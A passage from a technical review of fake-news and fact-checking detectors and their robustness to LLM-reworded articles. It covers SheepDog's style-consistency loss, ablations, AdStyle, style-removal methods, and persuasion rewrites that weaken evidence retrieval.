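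The figure for DeepSeek is weaker evidence because the same model sorted the articles into gossip and hard news before judging them. Two people checked the sorting on a sample of 400 articles. If DeepSeek tended to label doubtful-looking articles as gossip, part of its gap would come from the sorting. This can't be the main explanation, though, because GPT-5.2 did none of the sorting and its gap is similar in size.

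A prompted model's score also depends partly on the prompt, as the Reddit comparison showed. When the study's instructions gave the model the role of an entertainment-news fact-checker, DeepSeek's false alarms fell by about half with no detectable drop in the fakes it caught, but GPT-5.2's results hardly changed.

These results fit the lopsided pattern in the smaller models, where making articles sober had little effect on accuracy. But the style swap did not test true stories rewritten as tabloid ones, which caused most of the loss of accuracy in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, or false stories rewritten in a newspaper style. Scores from GPT-3.5 and from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters don't establish how GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 would handle either change.

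## Training on reworded text and checking claims against evidence

There are two broad kinds of remedy for these failures. One keeps the detector from using style, either by training it on reworded articles or by removing the style before it reads them. The other gives it outside evidence, so that it doesn't have to judge a claim by its wording. Both can also be used to test explanations for the failures. For example, if a detector fails because style predicted the label in its training data, removing that correlation should restore its accuracy.

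### How SheepDog learns to ignore style

SheepDog is the detector that Wu and colleagues built to withstand their own restyled test sets. Its training has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites every training article twice, once in a sober tone and once in a sensational or emotional one.
2. GPT-3.5 also reads each fake article and picks out its faults from a list of four: no credible sources, conflict with reputable sources, false or misleading information, and biased opinion.
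3. RoBERTa reads the original and both rewrites, and a small layer on top gives each version a probability of being fake.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the sum of three losses.

L = L_news + L_style + L_reasons

L_news is the ordinary classification loss, −log P(correct label), for the original article. L_style penalises the detector for judging the three versions differently:

L_style = ½ [KL(p, p_sober) + KL(p, p_sensational)]

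Here p is P(fake) for the original, and the other two are P(fake) for the rewrites. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With two possible answers it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. A detector could reduce L_style to zero by giving every article the same score, but L_news would then be high.

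L_reasons grows with the mistakes a second layer makes when it predicts the four faults from each version. Real articles count as having no faults, so the reasons partly repeat the real-or-fake label. After training, SheepDog needs no LLM to judge an article.

The earlier two-cue example shows how the style loss works. The detector weighted style at 2.20 and content at 1.10. If both cues correctly point to "fake", P(fake) is 0.96. A sober rewrite reverses the style cue and leaves the content alone, so P(fake) drops to 0.25. The divergence is 1.19 for this rewrite and zero for the sensational one, so L_style, their average, is 0.60. The classification loss for the same article is only 0.04. Minimising the sum of the two losses over all the articles lowers the weight on style to about 0.6 and leaves the weight on content close to 1.1, so the verdict follows content when the two cues disagree.

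### What happens without the rewrites

Wu and colleagues also ran an ablation, retraining SheepDog with one part missing at a time. The table gives macro-F1 on set A, where real articles read like the National Enquirer and fake ones like CNN.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 76.17 | 71.00 | 52.47 |
| SheepDog | 80.99 | 74.45 | 85.63 |
| SheepDog without the rewrites | 76.71 | 70.98 | 53.27 |
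| SheepDog without the reasons | 80.73 | 73.74 | 84.83 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the rewrites. On LUN, the rewrites alone add 32 points to RoBERTa's score, while the reasons alone add less than one.

Macro-F1 on clean (unaltered) articles rose by 1.0 points on PolitiFact, 1.7 on GossipCop and 10.9 on LUN, where it reached 93.04. In the two-cue example, ignoring style would lower clean accuracy because style still helps predict the label in the test articles. LUN's test articles probably come from new publishers, so a detector loses little by ignoring the style of the publishers it was trained on. Clean accuracy might well fall on a dataset such as ISOT, where the same publishers appear in both the training and test sets.

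The ablation fits the shortcut explanation, but RoBERTa may instead fail on unfamiliar prose, since the rewrites also expose it to sensational LLM prose. A comparison with UDA, an older method, helps a little to separate these explanations. UDA also penalises differing verdicts on versions of the same text, but it makes those versions by translating the text into another language and back. All three detectors below use BERT, and the scores are again for set A.

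| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.31 | 68.98 | 56.35 |
| UDA | 77.60 | 69.68 | 62.23 |
| SheepDog on BERT | 81.37 | 73.54 | 80.36 |

On LUN, UDA gained 6 points and SheepDog gained 24. When a method trains on extra versions of each article and penalizes inconsistent predictions, those versions therefore have to differ in the feature that the test changes.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a detector only on sensational rewrites of fake articles and sober rewrites of real ones. The detector would see both kinds of prose, but the link between tone and label would be stronger than before. The word-choice experiment by Wan and colleagues comes close to this test. Its result suggests that breaking the link matters more than familiarity with both kinds of prose, though their encoders were frozen and SheepDog's is not.

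Altered meaning can't account for much of RoBERTa's drop in score on LUN either, because SheepDog scored 85.63 on the same texts. They must still contain enough information to recover most of the original labels. That information could be a topic or a name, so the score doesn't prove that the rewording preserved the claims.

The ablation removed the rewrites and the style loss together, so it can't separate their effects. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with the rewrites as ordinary training examples, its scores on set A rose by about 8 points on each dataset, which suggests that the rewrites help even without a special loss.

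### Does the training carry over to other rewordings?

GPT-3.5 wrote both SheepDog's training rewrites and the articles in the test sets, so SheepDog might only have learned to handle GPT-3.5's prose. Wu and colleagues checked this by using Llama 2 instead of GPT-3.5 in training. On set A, SheepDog then scored 80.82 on PolitiFact, 74.04 on GossipCop and 81.87 on LUN. The LUN score was about 4 points lower than with GPT-3.5, where SheepDog's gain had been 33 points.

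The wording of the instructions mattered more. SheepDog scored about 86 on LUN when the instructions for the lurid training rewrites asked for a "sensational" tone, but about 77 when they asked for an "emotionally triggering" one. The choice of sober instruction changed the score by less than a point. Wu and colleagues' claim that the results are stable holds for PolitiFact and GossipCop, where the scores differ by less than 1.5 points, but on LUN, training works best when the rewrites resemble the tabloid articles in the test. Even the weaker versions score far above RoBERTa's 52, so some of the benefit remains when the resemblance is weaker.

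Park and colleagues tried to widen the range of styles used in training with AdStyle. In each of ten training rounds, an LLM proposes 30 rewriting instructions based on how well earlier ones confused the detector. AdStyle tests them on 30 articles and keeps three that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another. It then rewrites the whole training set with those three. The chosen styles included mockery and horror, which someone imitating a newspaper would be unlikely to choose.

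Their comparison on PolitiFact uses AUC. Each of the first two rows averages four publisher styles.

| Test rewrites | Ordinary training | UDA | SheepDog | AdStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher styles, by GPT-3.5 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| Publisher styles, by Gemini-Pro | 0.831 | 0.796 | 0.890 | 0.912 |
| Told to evade the detector | 0.888 | 0.862 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| Summaries | 0.852 | 0.836 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
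| Modelled on a real CNN article | 0.890 | 0.892 | 0.928 | 0.943 |
| Paraphraser trained to evade | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.900 | 0.921 |

GPT-3.5 wrote the training rewrites for AdStyle too, but AdStyle's lead over ordinary training was about the same on Gemini-Pro's rewrites (8.1 points) as on GPT-3.5's (8.5). SheepDog's lead was slightly larger on Gemini-Pro's rewrites than on GPT-3.5's. Both methods also did better than ordinary training on summaries, which neither used in training. UDA's results were much less consistent.

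These are the best results on unfamiliar rewording, but PolitiFact is small and AUC measures only the ranking. AdStyle's lead was also much smaller on GossipCop, where it scored 0.872, compared with 0.867 for SheepDog and 0.845 for ordinary training. The LLM's access to earlier scores seems important, because without it the PolitiFact average fell from 0.940 to 0.883. Choosing three of the 30 instructions at random gave 0.930, so the elaborate selection added little.

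A change of sentiment is a harder test for SheepDog because its training addressed tone in general rather than sentiment specifically. According to *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, making real articles negative and fake ones positive lowered SheepDog's macro-F1 by 11.5 points on PolitiFact and 6.4 on GossipCop. These drops are about half the size of RoBERTa's on PolitiFact and about two-fifths on GossipCop.

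But when Tahmasebi and colleagues made every GossipCop article neutral, SheepDog's macro-F1 was 39.63. It correctly identified 96 per cent of the fake articles and 7 per cent of the real ones. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that robustness to style doesn't fully transfer to sentiment. That doesn't explain why making articles neutral lowered the score far more than reversing their sentiment, particularly as SheepDog had trained on neutral rewrites of both classes. Like DistilBERT on ISOT's new subjects, SheepDog may still have ranked most articles correctly and needed only a new threshold. AUC would show whether it had, but they report only scores based on verdicts.

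### Removing the style before the detector reads the text

SheepDog and AdStyle still classify articles in the evader's own wording. An LLM can instead rewrite every article in the same way, both for training and before each verdict. Wan and colleagues tested three versions of this approach, which they called SMF. One paraphrases the text, one reduces it to a factual summary, and one neutralizes the suspect feature, such as sentiment.

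The table gives DeBERTa's average accuracy (in per cent) across the 16 datasets when a feature that predicted the label in training is reversed in the test. DeBERTa scored 80.2 per cent on the original texts.

| Feature | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 6.4 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Tone | 6.7 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
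| General rewriting instruction | 11.2 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 21.3 |
| Author's age | 74.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 |

Wan and colleagues report improvements of up to 838 per cent, which are possible only because the starting scores are so low. Among the reversed features that had substantially lowered DeBERTa's accuracy, its best result is still 23 percentage points below its clean accuracy. Many of the scores are below 50 per cent, so the planted cue was probably still causing some wrong verdicts.

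Paraphrasing raised accuracy by 50 points when the cue was word choice, but by less than 4 when it was sentiment. A paraphrase replaces words but usually keeps the sentiment. Paraphrasing helps to the extent that it removes the cue, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

Rewriting also lowers accuracy when there is little to remove. Changing the imagined author's age had barely altered the texts, and all three versions of SMF lowered accuracy on them by 2 to 5 points. Combining versions can help when the cue is strong. On the AntiVax tweets, neutralising sentiment gave 44.8 per cent accuracy, and adding summaries raised it to 69.2 per cent.

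Tahmasebi and colleagues built AdSent, a detector that uses an LLM to neutralise the sentiment of each article before Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, classifies it. They trained Llama 3.1 on articles neutralised in the same way. On PolitiFact, AdSent's macro-F1 was 89.90 for the original articles and 87.76 for the neutral ones. On neutral GossipCop articles, it scored 78.33, compared with 70.35 for DeBERTa.

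AdSent also did well on a kind of rewording it wasn't trained on. It scored between 84.4 and 87.7 on PolitiFact's four restyled sets, compared with 79.9 to 82.4 for SheepDog. However, the difference is only four or five articles out of 90, and AdSent is a much larger model than SheepDog, which uses RoBERTa. Tahmasebi and colleagues don't report results for a Llama 3.1 detector fine-tuned on the unaltered articles, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from removing sentiment.

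He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FACTGUARD*, call the effect of style-based training on unseen style attacks "uncertain". They propose having an LLM extract an article's topic and main events and comment on whether these agree with common sense. Their detector, FactGuard, combines the LLM's output with the original article. It scored 80.5 in macro-F1 on GossipCop, compared with 76.5 for RoBERTa on the same split. On Weibo21, a Chinese dataset, it scored 80.1, compared with 75.3 for BERT, the Chinese counterpart to RoBERTa.

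He and colleagues tested only unaltered articles, so these gains don't show that FactGuard is robust to rewording. FactGuard still takes the original text as input and could still use its style. The extracted content alone worked as well as the full article on GossipCop (76.9 compared with 76.5) but much worse on Weibo21 (69.0 compared with 76.8). A detector apparently needs little beyond the names and events on GossipCop, which is consistent with RoBERTa losing only 3 points there when publisher styles were reversed.

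None of these methods helps with a plausible falsehood that neither the text nor the model's stored knowledge gives away.

### Verdicts with and without evidence

In a fact-checking system, one program searches for relevant documents, and another reads them with the claim and gives a verdict. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) tested both stages on claims that an LLM had rewritten using persuasion techniques such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording.

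Leite and colleagues used two collections of claims about facts in Wikipedia. FEVER's claims average about 8 tokens, while those in FEVEROUS average about 25 and have evidence that includes tables. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, rewrote each claim with 23 techniques. Annotators checked 690 rewrites against the evidence without seeing the original claims, a stricter test than the checks of meaning described earlier. The researchers dropped eight techniques that had preserved the label in 80 per cent of cases or fewer. Among the 15 they kept, fewer than 1.5 per cent of rewrites had changed from true to false or the reverse.

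The next table gives the accuracy of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, in per cent. "With evidence" means that the model received the passages human annotators had marked as relevant (gold evidence), as if the search had worked perfectly.

| Claims | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4 | 94.3 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| Plain paraphrase | 75.7 | 91.2 | 62.9 | 88.2 |
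| Random persuasion technique | 68.2 | 76.4 | 57.5 | 72.6 |
| Worst of the 15 techniques | 4.3 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 25.0 |

Providing evidence raised accuracy in every comparison. With evidence, RoBERTa lost little accuracy when claims were simply paraphrased, but it lost 17 or 18 points when they were reworded using a random persuasion technique, a larger drop than without evidence. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, lost similar amounts on average, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

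Separating the two kinds of error shows the protection more clearly. These are percentages of the claims that RoBERTa judged correctly before the rewriting.

| Technique | False claims accepted, claim only | False claims accepted, with evidence | True claims rejected, claim only | True claims rejected, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, random | 30.6 | 7.0 | 21.7 | 39.2 |
| FEVER, worst | 99.6 | 75.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
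| FEVEROUS, random | 31.8 | 3.9 | 29.9 | 44.9 |
| FEVEROUS, worst | 99.7 | 43.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

When the rewording technique was chosen at random, giving RoBERTa evidence cut the share of false claims that evaded detection by more than three-quarters, but RoBERTa then classified about four in ten true claims as false. Some of those classifications may be reasonable, because Leite and colleagues had removed the "not enough information" category. If a rewrite adds a sentiment that the evidence doesn't mention, RoBERTa can still only classify it as true or false. The validation accepted a technique even if the original label no longer applied to up to a fifth of its rewrites, for instance because they had become impossible to verify. Even if RoBERTa classified all of those as false, they would account for only about half of the true claims it rejected.

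The worst-case figures use the most damaging of 15 rewrites for each claim. If the techniques worked independently at their published rates, at least one would get a false claim past RoBERTa when it is given evidence 74 per cent of the time on FEVER and 57 per cent on FEVEROUS. The measured figures are 76 and 43 per cent. The FEVER result is therefore about what 15 independent attempts would produce. The FEVEROUS rate is lower than independence predicts, so some of its claims seem to resist most of the techniques. Leite and colleagues suggest that richer evidence helps, though longer claims also contain more details to check.

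Vague wording was the most effective technique. When RoBERTa was given evidence, vague wording got 38 per cent of false claims past it on FEVER and 15 per cent on FEVEROUS. Techniques that attacked someone's reputation or changed the subject succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time. A vague claim has fewer exact numbers or dates for evidence to contradict. A vague version of a false claim may also be true, if it replaces a wrong date with a period that includes the right one. The annotators saw only 30 rewrites per technique, too few to rule out that rewording changed the correct label for a modest number of claims.

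None of these detectors had been trained on persuasive rewrites. Such training is an obvious defence to try given SheepDog's results, but Leite and colleagues did not test any defences.

### Training a detector that retrieves evidence

In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined retrieval with repeated training against an attacker. The attacker, a small LLM, changes facts in real news articles, for example by substituting a name or reversing an outcome, while keeping the neutral style of news. Unlike rewording, these changes are what make the article fake. They test whether a detector can notice a false detail without stylistic clues.

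The detector is a fine-tuned encoder that can also read three passages from a database of about 811,000 news articles. In each of five training rounds, the LLM writes 500 fake articles and the detector trains on them along with 500 real ones. The LLM then receives written criticism of its fakes, including the words that most influenced the detector, and uses it to write fakes that are harder to detect in the next round.

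Ma and colleagues report that retrieval improves detection whether the attacker or the detector uses it. The attacker retrieves passages to use as models of journalistic style, and the detector retrieves passages to compare an article's claims with other reports. Three passages worked better than one or five. The detector generally improved with each round of training, and the written criticism and the examples of successful fakes each helped. The finished system did better than other trained detectors and general-purpose LLMs, all of which also used retrieval.

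The detector also transferred better to fakes by an outside attacker not seen in training. This is evidence that it had learned more than the habits of a single generator. It doesn't show that the detector was checking facts, because an LLM wrote every fake article in the training data and none of the real ones. The detector could have learned to call LLM prose fake, as RoBERTa did in the experiments by Su and colleagues, and that rule would also work on another LLM's fakes. Adding faithful LLM paraphrases of the real articles would test for this. If the detector accepted them and still rejected the altered versions, it would have to be using the facts.

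### When the search for evidence fails

The gold-evidence scores apply only when the right passages reach the detector, but the search for them starts from the claim, which the evader wrote. Leite and colleagues tested two search programs. BM25 looks for pages that share words with the claim, giving more weight to rare ones. Contriever turns the claim and each page into lists of numbers and looks for pages with a similar meaning. The score, recall at 5, is the share of the required evidence that appears in the first five results.

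Rewording claims with a random persuasion technique lowered BM25's recall by 0.17 on FEVER and 0.16 on FEVEROUS. Contriever, which searches by meaning, held up better, losing 0.08 and 0.12. However, choosing the most damaging technique for each claim reduced both programs' recall to 0.09 or less on both datasets.

Techniques that fool the detector don't always disrupt the search for evidence. Repeating part of the claim lowered BM25's recall by only 0.06, because the words that identify the right page are still there. Vague wording lowered BM25's recall by 0.54 and Contriever's by 0.44, because it removes the names and dates used to find the right page. It also makes the claim harder to contradict if that page is found.

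A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the search finds the right evidence for a share r of claims, and that the detector does no better than a claim-only one on the rest. Averaged over the two datasets, vague wording got about 27 per cent of false claims past RoBERTa with evidence and 69 per cent without. The overall share is then

0.27r + 0.69(1 − r)

Each fall of 0.1 in r lets through about 4 more false claims in every 100, and a fall of 0.54 lets through about 23 more. Leite and colleagues measured the search and the verdict separately, so the figure for a complete system could differ. A detector given the wrong page might do worse than one given no page, or it might be more likely to reject the claim.

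Evidence helps most when a claim names something specific and a reliable source has already covered it. The RADAR database can supply other outlets' reports of the same event, but a new rumour may have none. The detector must then rely on the claim's wording or give no verdict. A system that can prompt for the missing name or date, or send a vague claim to a person, would not have to label a claim true or false when it can't look it up.
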